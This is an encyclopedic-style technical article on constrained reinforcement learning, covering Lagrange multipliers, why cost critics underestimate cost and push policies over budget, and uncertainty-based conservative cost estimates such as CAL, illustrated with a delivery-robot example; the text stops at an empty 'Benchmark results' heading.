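# Pessimistic cost estimates and safety margins in constrained reinforcement learning

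## Cost limits, cost critics and the Lagrange multiplier

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent is usually a program that controls a robot, a vehicle or a simulation of one. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, and limits it. Cost may measure collisions, steps above a speed limit or motor wear. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost at or below the limit.

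An agent has to estimate its expected cost from experience, and if the estimate is too low, the agent can exceed its cost limit. Some researchers guard against this by deliberately raising the estimate, which makes it pessimistic. Others train the agent against a limit lower than the true one, and the difference between the two limits is the safety margin. Either precaution can reduce reward, because the agent may avoid actions that would earn more reward and still keep its cost within the true limit.

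### The constrained decision process

The mathematical problem predates deep learning. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, maximised the long-run average reward of a random process under a hard limit on its long-run average cost. The usual modern form is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where each action leads from each state. Every action in every state carries a reward r and a cost c. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the cost limit d completes the list. A policy π is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. Its expected cumulative reward and cost are

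J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The agent's task is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. A policy that meets this condition is feasible. Some papers drop the discounting and add up the cost of a whole episode, or use the average cost per step.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue against simply subtracting a cost penalty from the reward, because nobody can determine the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe agent, and too severe a penalty may yield one that learns nothing. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A cost limit expresses this threshold directly. They also address the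 objection that a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe agent just as a badly designed reward can, replying that methods for learning rewards from human data could learn costs too.

An agent does not know the probabilities that govern its environment, so it cannot compute J_R or J_C. It learns two functions instead, usually neural networks. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) predicts the cumulative reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and the cost critic Q_c(s, a) predicts the cumulative cost. When the agent takes action a in state s, incurs cost c and lands in state s′, the learning algorithm moves Q_c(s, a) a little towards c + γQ_c(s′, a′), where a′ is an action the policy would choose in s′. Because this target includes one of the critic's own predictions, the critic can learn from single steps without waiting for an episode to end.

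If the reward critic overestimates the value of every action by 3, the ranking of the actions doesn't change and the policy still improves. But a constant error in the cost critic can matter, because its estimate is compared with a fixed limit, d. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when the true cost is on one side of d and the estimate is on the other, the penalty on cost moves in the wrong direction. A small error is enough to cause this when the policy's cost is close to the limit.

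### The multiplier as a price

Most algorithms handle the limit by turning the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. They introduce a Lagrange multiplier, λ ≥ 0, and look for

max over π of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

With λ held fixed this is plain reinforcement learning in which every unit of cost takes λ off the reward. The term λd is the same for all policies and does not affect the choice between them. The algorithm then adjusts λ after each round of policy improvement:

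λ ← max(0, λ + η(estimated cost − d)),

where η is a small step size. If cost appears to be over the limit, λ rises and the policy pays more for cost in the next round. If cost appears to be under, λ falls, though never below zero. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive carefully, earning a reward of 4 per run at a cost of 10, or fast, earning 10 at a cost of 40. The limit d on the average cost per run is 25. If the robot drives fast in a share p of its runs, its average reward is 4 + 6p and its average cost is 10 + 30p. Both rise with p, and the cost reaches the limit at p = 1/2, so the best feasible policy drives fast in half of the runs and earns an average reward of 7.

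The Lagrangian is 4 + 15λ for careful driving and 10 − 15λ for fast driving. The two values are equal at λ = 6/30 = 0.2.

| Behaviour | Reward | Cost | Value at λ = 0.1 | Value at λ = 0.2 | Value at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Fast | 10 | 40 | 8.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Half and half | 7 | 25 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the penalty per unit of cost is below 0.2, the robot does best to drive fast all the time, and if it is above 0.2, to drive carefully all the time. A designer who fixed the penalty by hand would therefore get either fast driving, with a cost of 40, or careful driving, with a reward of 4. At exactly 0.2, the two behaviours tie. The same number gives the effect of changing the cost limit. Each extra unit of permitted cost adds 0.2 to the reward, and each unit that a designer takes off the limit as a safety margin (κ) reduces the reward by 0.2.

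The update now runs with η = 0.002 and exactly known costs. λ starts at 0, so the robot drives fast and exceeds the cost limit by 15, which raises λ by 0.03. After seven such runs, λ reaches 0.21 and the robot switches to careful driving. Its cost is then 15 below the limit, so λ drops to 0.18 and the robot drives fast again. It continues to alternate between the two. Its average cost tends to 25 and its average reward to 7, although no single run has either value.

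Ties like the one at 0.2 also matter in theory. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show that an agent can have the right multipliers and still lack the right policy, because several policies tie and some of them break the constraints. In their example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions (in cost form, at most two thirds of its time outside each). No fixed weighting of the goals guarantees that a learner will find a policy that does this. They therefore keep updating the multipliers while the agent acts, as the alternating robot does. They prove that the resulting behaviour meets the constraints in the long run and loses at most ηB²/2 in reward per constraint, where B bounds the gap between the constrained quantity and its target at any step. For the robot, with each run counted as one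 step, B is 15 and the loss is at most 0.225. But the theorem assumes that the multiplier update uses an unbiased estimate of the constrained quantity, so it does not cover a cost critic that underestimates cost.

The solution is normally a mixture like the robot's. With a single limit, according to *Fast Adaptation of Activity Sensing Policies in Mobile Devices* (2016), an optimal policy mixes the policies found just above and just below the best multiplier. The paper's formula gives the share of the lower-cost policy as (40 − 25)/(40 − 10), or one half, in the robot's case. The agent can mix policies by randomising its actions in some states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, in finite problems with K limits on average cost, a policy never has to randomise in more than K states. The agent can instead choose one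 policy at random at the start and keep to it. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that this choice needs at most r + 1 deterministic policies when r independent limits bind.

A robot that tosses a coin before each run can satisfy the limit even though half of its runs cost 40, because the limit applies only to the average. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) criticise the whole family of methods on these grounds: they bound expected cumulative cost and so give only probabilistic safety. A constraint on expected cost is therefore unsuitable where a single bad run is intolerable, however accurate the critic is.

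### Why the best policy sits at the limit

The robot's best policy uses its entire cost budget, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose the best feasible policy cost only 20 out of an allowed 25, while some infeasible policy earned more. The agent could follow the infeasible policy in a small share of its runs, keep its average cost at or below 25, and earn more than the supposed best. So a policy that leaves some of the budget unused can be the best only if no policy, feasible or not, earns more. In that case the limit doesn't reduce the reward the agent can earn, and λ can fall to zero.

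Training also pushes the policy's cost towards the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the limit as a setpoint, a target value at which the multiplier has to hold the cost while reward learning pushes it up. A policy at the limit has no safety margin. If the limit and the estimated cost are both 25, and the estimate is one unit too low, the true cost is 26 and the policy is infeasible.

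The control view also explains why cost swings around the limit during training. The standard update of λ adds up past violations, which makes it a form of integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller reacts late and overshoots. Stooke and colleagues added terms for the current violation and its rate of change, which made the swings much smaller but did not eliminate them. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, still start from the problem that once the policy becomes feasible, λ falls, reward dominates the policy update, and the policy moves back over the boundary.

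A policy whose true cost is below d is strictly safe, and its slack, φ, is the difference between d and that cost. Careful driving has a slack of 25 − 10 = 15. Convergence proofs commonly assume that some strictly safe policy exists, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2021) states the assumption in terms of cost, requiring a policy whose average cost is below the limit by more than a fixed amount.

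The assumption keeps the best multiplier finite. At that multiplier, no policy has a Lagrangian value above 7, the best feasible reward. This includes careful driving, so 4 + 15λ ≤ 7, and λ can be at most 3/15 = 0.2. In general, the best multiplier is at most the reward gap between the best feasible policy and a strictly safe one, divided by the slack φ. With the same gap of 3 and a slack of only 1, the bound would be 3. Problems with little slack can therefore have a large multiplier, so that each unit of cost offsets a lot of reward.

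### Fresh data and stored data

An on-policy algorithm learns only from data that the current policy has gathered, and discards the data after the update. An off-policy algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Much of its data therefore comes from earlier versions of the policy. PPO-Lag, a common on-policy method, adds a Lagrange multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO). SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag do the same for the off-policy algorithms soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed DDPG (TD3).

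Reusing data greatly reduces the interaction needed, which matters more when each interaction may do damage, but it also reduces accuracy. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes PPO-Lag as more stable but less sample-efficient than SAC-Lag, whose value estimates can be biased. Wu and colleagues say this bias is why most methods with a Lagrange multiplier were on-policy up to 2024.

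On-policy and off-policy algorithms also differ in how they update the multiplier λ. An on-policy algorithm can use the cost measured in its latest runs, as in the scheme of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. In the off-policy form that Liu and colleagues set out, the algorithm draws states from the replay buffer, uses the current policy to choose an action in each, and predicts the cost with the cost critic. The policy update minimises the average of −Q_r + λQ_c over those states, and λ changes by η times the average of Q_c − d. Both updates depend on the same critic, with no measured total cost to correct either of them. Even a perfect critic would not give exactly J_C, because the constraint concerns cost from the start of an episode, whereas the buffer holds states from every stage.

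### The standard tests

Much of the evidence on deep agents comes from two kinds of simulated task. One is the set of navigation tasks in Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2019. A robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects, and the layout changes with every episode. The robot is a simple point, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged walker. Each step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit d to 25, so a feasible policy may be unsafe in at most 2.5% of its steps on average. For a policy that incurs cost at that rate throughout, a critic with discount factor γ = 0.99 would estimate a cost of about 2.5 instead of 25, because its discount weights sum to only about 100. The limit must be converted to the same discounted scale before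 it is compared with the critic's estimate.

Safety and reward conflict strongly in these tasks. In 2019, PPO-Lag removed about 97% of the excess cost of unconstrained PPO but kept only 24% of its return, averaged over the 18 environments with obstacles. Newer algorithms have improved on the basic multiplier methods. Liu and colleagues report far fewer violations than SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag at similar or better return.

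The other kind of task is running under a speed limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, includes it. Simulated walking and running robots get more reward for moving faster, which pushes them toward the limit. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) sets the limit at half the top speed of an agent trained with PPO for ten million steps, and assigns a cost of 1 whenever the robot exceeds it.

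Cost scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes the cost in the newer suite's goal tasks as increasing with how deep the robot goes into a danger zone, whereas in Safety Gym the cost was a flat 1 for each step inside one. A cost limit of 25 therefore permits different behaviour in the two suites.

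## How cost estimates come out too low and push a policy over its budget

A cost critic's estimates can be too low on average for the actions the agent chooses, even if its errors cancel out across all actions. This happens because the agent favours actions with low estimated costs, and some of those estimates are low only because the critic's error happens to be negative.

### The selection effect

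Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, described this effect for reward: a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate what it will earn. For cost, the signs reverse. Let Q(a) be the true cost of action a in some state, and let the critic's estimate be Q(a) + ε(a), where each error ε(a) averages zero. Call the action with the lowest true cost a*. The lowest estimate of all cannot be higher than the estimate for a*, so

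min over a of [Q(a) + ε(a)] ≤ Q(a*) + ε(a*).

Averaging over the noise removes ε(a*) and leaves

E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q.

The left side is strictly smaller than the right if noise sometimes pushes another action's estimate below that of a*.

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The lower of the two estimates averages 10 − 2/√π, or about 8.9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages about 6.9. The agent's choice doesn't change the true cost, but on average the agent underestimates that cost by about 1.1 with two actions and 3.1 with ten. Thrun and Schwartz assumed errors uniformly distributed between −e and e. For n equally good actions, their formula gives a bias of e(n − 1)/(n + 1) before discounting, which is e/3 for two actions and 9e/11 for ten.

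The bias shrinks when the actions' true costs differ. If the true costs are 10 and 14, with the same noise, the lower estimate averages 9.9. The agent picks the costlier action about 8% of the time, so the true cost of its choices averages 10.3, and it underestimates that cost by only 0.4. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the effect to be large in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to places of about equal value, and smaller in games, where few moves are good. Many standard safety tasks are navigation tasks.

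These figures assume independent errors, but a neural network generalises between similar actions, so its errors for them are likely to be similar. If every action had the same error, selection would add no bias. With a correlation of 0.75 between the two errors, the bias in the two-action example halves from 1.1 to about 0.56. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that real errors are generally dependent and that the consequences are hard to quantify.

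An agent like SAC-Lag does not search a list of actions for the cheapest one. It adjusts a policy network in small steps, partly in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, adapt the argument to this case. Imagine two small updates from the same starting policy. One follows the true cost and produces policy π, and the other follows the critic and produces policy π̂. Write Q for the true cost and Q̂ for the critic's estimate, both averaged over states. For small enough steps,

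Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂).

The update that follows the critic lowers the estimated cost at least as much as the update that follows the true cost, so Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π). Likewise, the update that follows the true cost lowers the true cost at least as much as the other update, so Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂). If we assume that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π, then Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π), and the three inequalities together give Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q(π̂). An unbiased critic satisfies this assumption, but the agent can still underestimate the cost of π̂, the policy it actually adopts. The argument fails if the critic overestimates the cost of π by enough, so remedies that raise the estimate may help.

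### How the multiplier changes the selection

Under a cost limit, the policy looks for a high value of Q_r − λQ_c, so the size of λ determines how strongly it selects for negative cost errors. Take two actions with the same true reward and the same true cost. Let the reward and cost errors each have a standard deviation of 2, with correlation ρ between the reward error and the cost error of the same action. If the agent picks the action with the higher score, the average cost error of its choice is

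(2/√π) · (ρ − λ) / √(1 + λ² − 2λρ).

| λ | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 0.2 | −0.22 | −0.71 | +0.37 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.98 | −0.56 |
| 5 | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.11 |

If the errors are independent and λ = 0, the cost critic does not affect the choice of action, so selection cannot bias the cost estimate. As λ grows, the bias approaches −1.13, the value for an agent that chooses actions by cost alone. Since λ rises when the policy appears to be over the limit, the estimates become least reliable when reducing cost has the most weight in the agent's choices. Gao and colleagues also expect underestimation mainly during violations, because that is when the policy update minimises cost.

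Correlated errors matter most when λ is small. An untried shortcut past a danger zone might look both more rewarding and less costly than it is. If errors often combine in this way (a negative ρ), the agent underestimates its cost even when λ is zero. If the critics instead tend to overestimate reward and cost together, the agent overestimates its cost when λ is small. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) argue in *COP-Q* that reward and cost errors are usually correlated, because reward and safety are, and that existing methods mostly ignore this. The direction and strength of the correlation will depend on the task.

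### How a small bias grows

Because the critic learns partly from its own estimates, an error in one state spreads to the states that lead to it. Suppose every update makes the target too low by b. One step before the end of an episode the estimate is too low by b, two steps before the end by b + γb, and L steps before the end by

b(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ).

As L grows, this approaches b/(1 − γ), which is 100b for γ = 0.99. A bias of 0.05 per update then becomes about 0.5 ten steps from the end, 3.2 a hundred steps from the end and almost 5 at the start of a 1,000-step episode. Thrun and Schwartz sum the same kind of series in one of their proofs. The sum is a worst case because it assumes the same bias in every state. A state where one action clearly has the lowest cost adds little bias of its own, but its estimate still includes the bias from later states.

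In the worst case, the two-action bias of 1.1 would grow to about 112 at γ = 0.99, more than ten times the true cost of 10. The estimate would then be far below zero, although real costs are never negative. Something similar can happen in practice. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a SAC-Lag cost critic that fell to about −800 when the possible values lay between 0 and 100, and the agent's return collapsed with it. The policy was minimising λQ_c, and nothing prevented the estimate from falling further. The paper's fix is to prevent negative estimates, but this would still allow an estimate of 5 when the true cost is 10.

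In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz found the same kind of failure with reward when they trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle. One of their function approximators often gave values that were too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. With their most successful approximator, learning failed completely once the discount factor γ reached 0.98. Deep agents now commonly learn with γ = 0.99, and algorithms such as TD3 limit the overestimation by training two reward critics and using the lower of their estimates. A cost critic needs the higher of the two estimates, because using the lower one would make the underestimation of cost worse.

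### Why stored data makes it worse

The selection effect is proportional to the noise. If the standard deviation in the first example doubles to 4, the lowest of two estimates averages 7.7 instead of 8.9, and the lowest of ten averages 3.8 instead of 6.9.

Old data makes the critic's estimates noisier for the actions that the current policy would choose. The training target uses an estimate for such an action, and if earlier policies rarely took it, the critic must extrapolate. The current policy may also favour the action because the extrapolated cost is too low. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger errors of off-policy methods to this mismatch between the data and the policy.

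Training longer on the same data does not necessarily help a policy stay within its cost limit. Wu and colleagues ran competing off-policy algorithms on two tasks with 1, 10 and 20 updates per step of experience. The extra updates increased reward but did not improve compliance with the limit.

An agent that keeps acting in its environment will eventually take the underestimated action and incur the real cost. It can use that experience to correct the critic, but only after the damage is done. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, never gets this correction. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that selection pushes the cost estimate down in this setting, and that bootstrapping can then accumulate a large bias.

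### A ranking and a fixed limit

If every cost estimate is too low by b, the policy's choice between actions does not change. Each action's score Q_r − λQ_c rises by the same λb. The damage comes through the multiplier, which moves by

η(J_C − b − d) = η(J_C − (d + b)).

So a critic that reads b too low has the same effect as a cost limit that is b too high.

The delivery robot from the previous section has a cost limit of 25. It earns a reward of 4 at a cost of 10 by driving carefully, or 10 at a cost of 40 by driving fast. Suppose its critic underestimates both costs by 5. Fast driving now appears to cost 35, 10 over the limit, and raises λ by 0.02 per run. Careful driving appears to cost 5, 20 under the limit, and lowers λ by 0.04. λ therefore holds steady when the robot makes two fast runs for every careful one. At that ratio, its true average cost is 30 and its average reward is 8 instead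 of 7.

The error would not be apparent from the training record. The estimated cost averages exactly 25, and λ settles around 0.2, as it would with a perfect critic. The only visible difference is a higher reward, which looks like an improvement. Detecting the error requires measuring the true cost.

The critic may also underestimate the cost of only the dangerous behaviour. Suppose its estimate is correct for careful driving but is 30 instead of 40 for fast driving. The robot can then drive fast in three quarters of its runs before its estimated cost reaches 25, at which point its true cost is 32.5.

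Wu and colleagues point out that a small error near the limit can move λ the wrong way. With a step size of 0.002, an error of 0.2 changes a single update by only 0.0004, but a systematic error shifts every update in the same direction.

Approximation errors in the reward critic can lead to a worse policy even when it ranks the actions correctly, so Guo and colleagues are a little too generous in saying that such errors do no harm. Suppose the robot can also drive at medium speed, with a reward of 8 and a cost of 25, and that this is now its best policy. If the reward critic estimates the reward of medium speed as 6, it still ranks the three speeds correctly, but a half-and-half mixture of careful and fast driving appears better, at 7. The robot chooses the mixture and loses one unit of reward, while its cost stays at 25. As long as the cost critic is accurate, an error about reward lowers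 the policy's reward but doesn't push it over budget, as an error about cost can.

### Converting the budget

An accurate critic can also approve an infeasible policy if the limit is on the wrong scale. For an episode of T steps, the usual conversion from an episode total to the critic's discounted scale is

discounted limit = d(1 − γᵀ)/(T(1 − γ)).

With d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this gives the 2.5 from the previous section. If the critic's estimate is 0.5 too low on this scale, the policy can take about five extra unsafe steps per episode. In the worst case, a bias of 0.005 per update is enough to produce that error.

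The formula assumes that cost is spread evenly over the episode. The table below shows a perfect critic's cost estimates for three policies that each incur a total cost of 25, one unit per unsafe step. It gives the estimate at the start of the episode and the average over all states, which is closer to what an off-policy algorithm uses.

| When the cost occurs | Discounted cost from the start | Average over all states in the episode |
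|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| In the first 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.30 |
| In the last 25 steps | 0.001 | 2.50 |

All three policies are exactly at the limit. But when discounted cost is measured from the start of the episode, the policy with early costs appears to be nine times over the converted limit, while the one with late costs appears to have almost no cost. A policy that is safe for 500 steps and unsafe for the next 500 would have a total cost of 500 but a discounted cost of only 0.65 from the start. Averaging over all states would reveal this policy's high cost, but it underestimates the cost of policies whose costs come early. Either way, the multiplier receives a misleading signal, even though the critic's estimates are correct.

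Published implementations handle the two scales differently. The SAC-Lag baseline in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* avoids the conversion by updating λ from the measured cost of episodes, which is on the same scale as its limit of 25. Its critic affects only the policy update. The pseudocode of Wu and colleagues compares the critic's estimate directly with d and discounts cost at 0.99, so d has to be on the discounted scale. FSRL, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, has a SAC-Lag agent with separate settings for the cost limit and the discount factor, which is 0.99 by default. Anyone who enters a limit of 25 needs to know whether the software compares it with the discounted or undiscounted total.

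Gao and colleagues define the constrained quantity as discounted cost, with γ = 0.99, and use a limit of 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Under this definition, if each unsafe step costs 1, a policy could be unsafe in about a quarter of its steps. That would be about 250 steps in a full-length episode, ten times what an undiscounted limit of 25 allows. If the multiplier instead uses undiscounted episode totals, the limit is a total cost of 25 per episode.

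### Measurements of the bias

Researchers measure a critic's bias by running the current policy many times, averaging the discounted cost and comparing that average with the critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lag on two tasks, using 100 test episodes per measurement. The critic severely underestimated cost during training, and the policy complied poorly with the limit. When they replaced the estimate with an upper confidence bound from several critics, the bound stayed above the measured cost. They plot the gap but do not state its average size.

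Comparing a critic's estimates with the true cost requires using the same states for both. If cost is spread evenly over an episode, even a perfect critic's estimates average 2.25 across the episode's states, while test episodes run from the start have an average cost of 2.50. If the critic's estimates came from stored states, about a tenth of the true cost would therefore appear as underestimation even if the critic had no error.

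Gao and colleagues compared cost estimates for various states with the true values for the same states, averaging over 1,000 episodes. This makes the reference value about three times as precise as averaging over 100 would. For example, if discounted cost has a standard deviation of 3 across episodes, the standard error falls from 0.3 to about 0.1. They tested two on-policy algorithms, the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits how far the policy can change in each update and solves for the best change that appears to satisfy the constraint. Both algorithms' critics consistently and significantly underestimated cost across several environments.

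Neither algorithm reuses data from old policies, so stored data cannot be the only source of the bias. But the bias may have different effects than in SAC-Lag. An on-policy algorithm can update the multiplier λ from measured cost, in which case a uniform error in the critic does not affect λ. The measurements show that the critics underestimate cost, but not how many of the violations this explains.

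Gao and colleagues also gave the PID Lagrangian method two cost critics and used the higher estimate, much as TD3 uses the lower of two reward estimates. On two navigation tasks this reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. They suggest that the two networks change slowly and remain correlated, so their errors tend to be similar. Their own method adds an artificial cost near previously visited unsafe states, which brought the bias closer to zero.

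Sparse cost signals may also make cost estimates too low. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tracked the bias of several off-policy algorithms on five navigation tasks, with ten runs of each. Although the algorithms already included some protection against low cost estimates, they underestimated cost early in training, and the policies exceeded the limit in both training and test episodes during that period. They attribute the underestimation to the sparse cost signal. Most steps in these tasks incur no cost, so a critic whose estimates start near zero would underestimate cost until the agent had been in enough unsafe situations, even without any selection effect. In the paper's own algorithm, which pools the predictions of several critics, the bias approached zero as training went on.

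## The case for adding an uncertainty term to the cost estimate

A cost critic is likely to make its largest errors on actions that the agent has rarely tried. Supporters of an uncertainty term therefore want to add a penalty to each action's predicted cost that increases with the uncertainty of the prediction. The penalty should shrink as the agent gathers data, so that the policy gives up less and less reward by being cautious.

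Wu and colleagues based their Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL) algorithm on this idea. CAL extends SAC-Lag with an uncertainty term that raises the cost estimate according to how much several critics disagree, and a penalty that stabilizes training so that the disagreement can shrink.

### A bound from several critics

CAL trains E cost critics instead of one. They share an architecture and learn from the same stored data, but start from different random weights. With plenty of data on an action, the critics should arrive at similar estimates. With little data, their estimates still depend on the starting weights and tend to differ. CAL uses this disagreement as its measure of uncertainty:

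Q_UCB(s, a) = mean of the E estimates + k × their standard deviation.

The constant k sets the size of the uncertainty term. The resulting upper confidence bound replaces the single cost estimate in both the policy update and the update of λ. Each critic's training targets use its own predictions without the added term, so the term doesn't accumulate from state to state, although an underestimate within a critic still can.

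If four critics estimate a policy's cost as 20, 22, 24 and 30 in a single-state task with a cost limit d of 25, the mean is 24 and the standard deviation is √14, or about 3.7. With k = 0.5, the bound is 25.9, so the policy counts as over the limit and λ rises, even though the mean is 1 below the limit. After more training, the estimates might be 23, 24, 24 and 25. The mean is still 24, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.7 and the bound to 24.4, so the policy now counts as feasible.

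The bound also counteracts the selection effect. In the earlier example, every action had a true cost of 10 and each estimate's error had a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the average of the lowest estimate when the four critics' errors are independent.

| What the agent minimises | Two actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| One critic's estimate | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| Mean of four critics | 9.4 | 8.5 |
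| Mean + 0.5 × standard deviation | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Mean + 2 × standard deviation | 12.2 | 10.7 |

Averaging four critics halves the bias in the cost estimate, even before the uncertainty term is added. With that term weighted by k = 0.5, the agent slightly overestimates its cost when it has two actions and still underestimates it when it has ten, so the right k depends on the task. If all four critics make the same error, neither averaging nor the uncertainty term helps.

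### Why the conservative set lies inside the feasible one

Suppose that the bound, averaged over the states a policy visits, is never below the policy's true cost. Any policy whose bound is at most d must then have a true cost of at most d:

{π : average bound ≤ d} ⊆ {π : true cost ≤ d}.

Adding an uncertainty term to the cost estimate restricts the agent's search to a smaller set of policies, all of them feasible. The estimate doesn't have to be an upper bound on the true cost in every state, because an overestimate in one state can offset an underestimate in another.

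The bound does not always hold. If the critics' mean and standard deviation described a normal distribution for the true cost, the true cost would lie below the bound with a probability of 98% for k = 2, but only 69% for k = 0.5. Wu and colleagues first demonstrated the bound with k = 2, whereas CAL uses 0.5 on nearly all tasks. CAL's bound started above the measured cost, as intended, on Hopper, a one-legged running robot, but not on PointButton2, a navigation task. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure on PointButton2 to the sparse cost signal. A likely reason is that critics trained on few unsafe steps all predict a cost near zero. Their predictions then differ little, so the uncertainty term is small even though the agent has little relevant data.

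When the bound does hold, it also excludes some feasible policies. Suppose the delivery robot's critics are right on average and the surcharge is 1 for careful driving and 3 for fast driving. The bounds are then 11 and 43, while the true costs are 10 and 40. The robot can drive fast in 44% of its runs instead of 50%. Its true cost is 23.1, and its reward falls from 7 to 6.6. Halving both surcharges raises the reward to 6.8.

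### The augmented Lagrangian

Wu and colleagues argue that tuning k cannot precisely control this gap, because the critics' disagreement is unstable. They therefore use the augmented Lagrangian method to try to steady the training. The method dates to work by Hestenes and Powell in 1969, as Cheng, Yuan and colleagues note in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026).

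Write Ĉ for the average bound. The method first turns the limit into an equation, Ĉ − d + u = 0, where u ≥ 0 is the unused part of the budget. It then adds a quadratic penalty for breaking the equation and picks the best u for the current policy. The result is an objective with two cases:

J_R − λ(Ĉ − d) − (c/2)(Ĉ − d)², if d − Ĉ < λ/c;

J_R alone, otherwise.

Here c is the strength of the penalty, not the cost of a step. When the policy is far enough below the limit, cost drops out of the objective altogether. Differentiating with respect to Ĉ gives the price that the policy actually pays per unit of cost, the rectified multiplier:

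λ̃ = max(0, λ − c(d − Ĉ)).

If the estimated cost is above the limit d, the multiplier λ̃ is higher than λ and reduces the policy's cost faster. If the estimated cost is below d, λ̃ is lower than λ and can be zero. The lower multiplier matters after a violation, when λ is still high and would keep pushing the cost down even though the policy is already within the limit.

In the delivery robot example, with exact costs and λ = 0.2, careful driving, fast driving and an even mixture of the two tie, so λ alone does not single out the mixture. A penalty with c = 0.01 lowers the objective by 0.005 × 15², or about 1.1, for both careful and fast driving but leaves it unchanged for the mixture, which becomes the single best policy. The penalty also makes a wrong λ less harmful. At λ = 0.1 without the penalty, the robot would drive fast all the time, at a cost of 40. With it, the best policy is the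 one at which λ̃ equals 0.2, which has a cost of 35 for c = 0.01 and 26 for c = 0.1.

CAL sets c to 10 or more. At c = 10 and λ = 0.2, a cost estimate 0.02 below the limit reduces the weight on the cost to zero, and an estimate 0.1 above the limit raises it to 1.2. Small changes in the estimate near the limit therefore change the weight sharply.

However, the penalty does not correct the estimate. If Ĉ is 5 too low, the penalty will hold the robot steadily at a true cost of 30. *COP-Q* (Li et al.) adopts the augmented Lagrangian to remedy underestimated cost, but this can help only indirectly, by changing the data from which the critics learn.

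Wu and colleagues prove that the penalty doesn't move the local optima, provided that λ is positive whenever the limit binds and that some standard second-order conditions hold. They also prove that if c is large enough, the combined speed of change in the policy and λ decreases steadily near a local optimum. The second proof, which adapts a 1987 argument by Platt and Barr, treats training as continuous and the estimates as fixed functions of the policy, although real critics keep changing as they learn.

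### How the boundary is supposed to move

According to Wu and colleagues, the uncertainty term and the penalty work together. The penalty keeps the policy close to a local optimum, so new data come mostly from the region around it. These data bring the critics' estimates there closer to the true cost and to each other. The uncertainty term therefore shrinks, policies whose estimated cost was previously too high become acceptable, and the conservative set expands towards the true limit.

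On Hopper and PointButton2, the standard deviation of the critics' cost estimates fell towards zero during training, and the gap between the bound and the measured cost closed. This fits the explanation, though ordinary learning from a growing dataset could produce the same trend. The expansion is also local. If an agent avoids a high-reward action because its critics' cost estimates differ, it collects little data on that action, and the estimates may continue to differ.

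### Benchmark results

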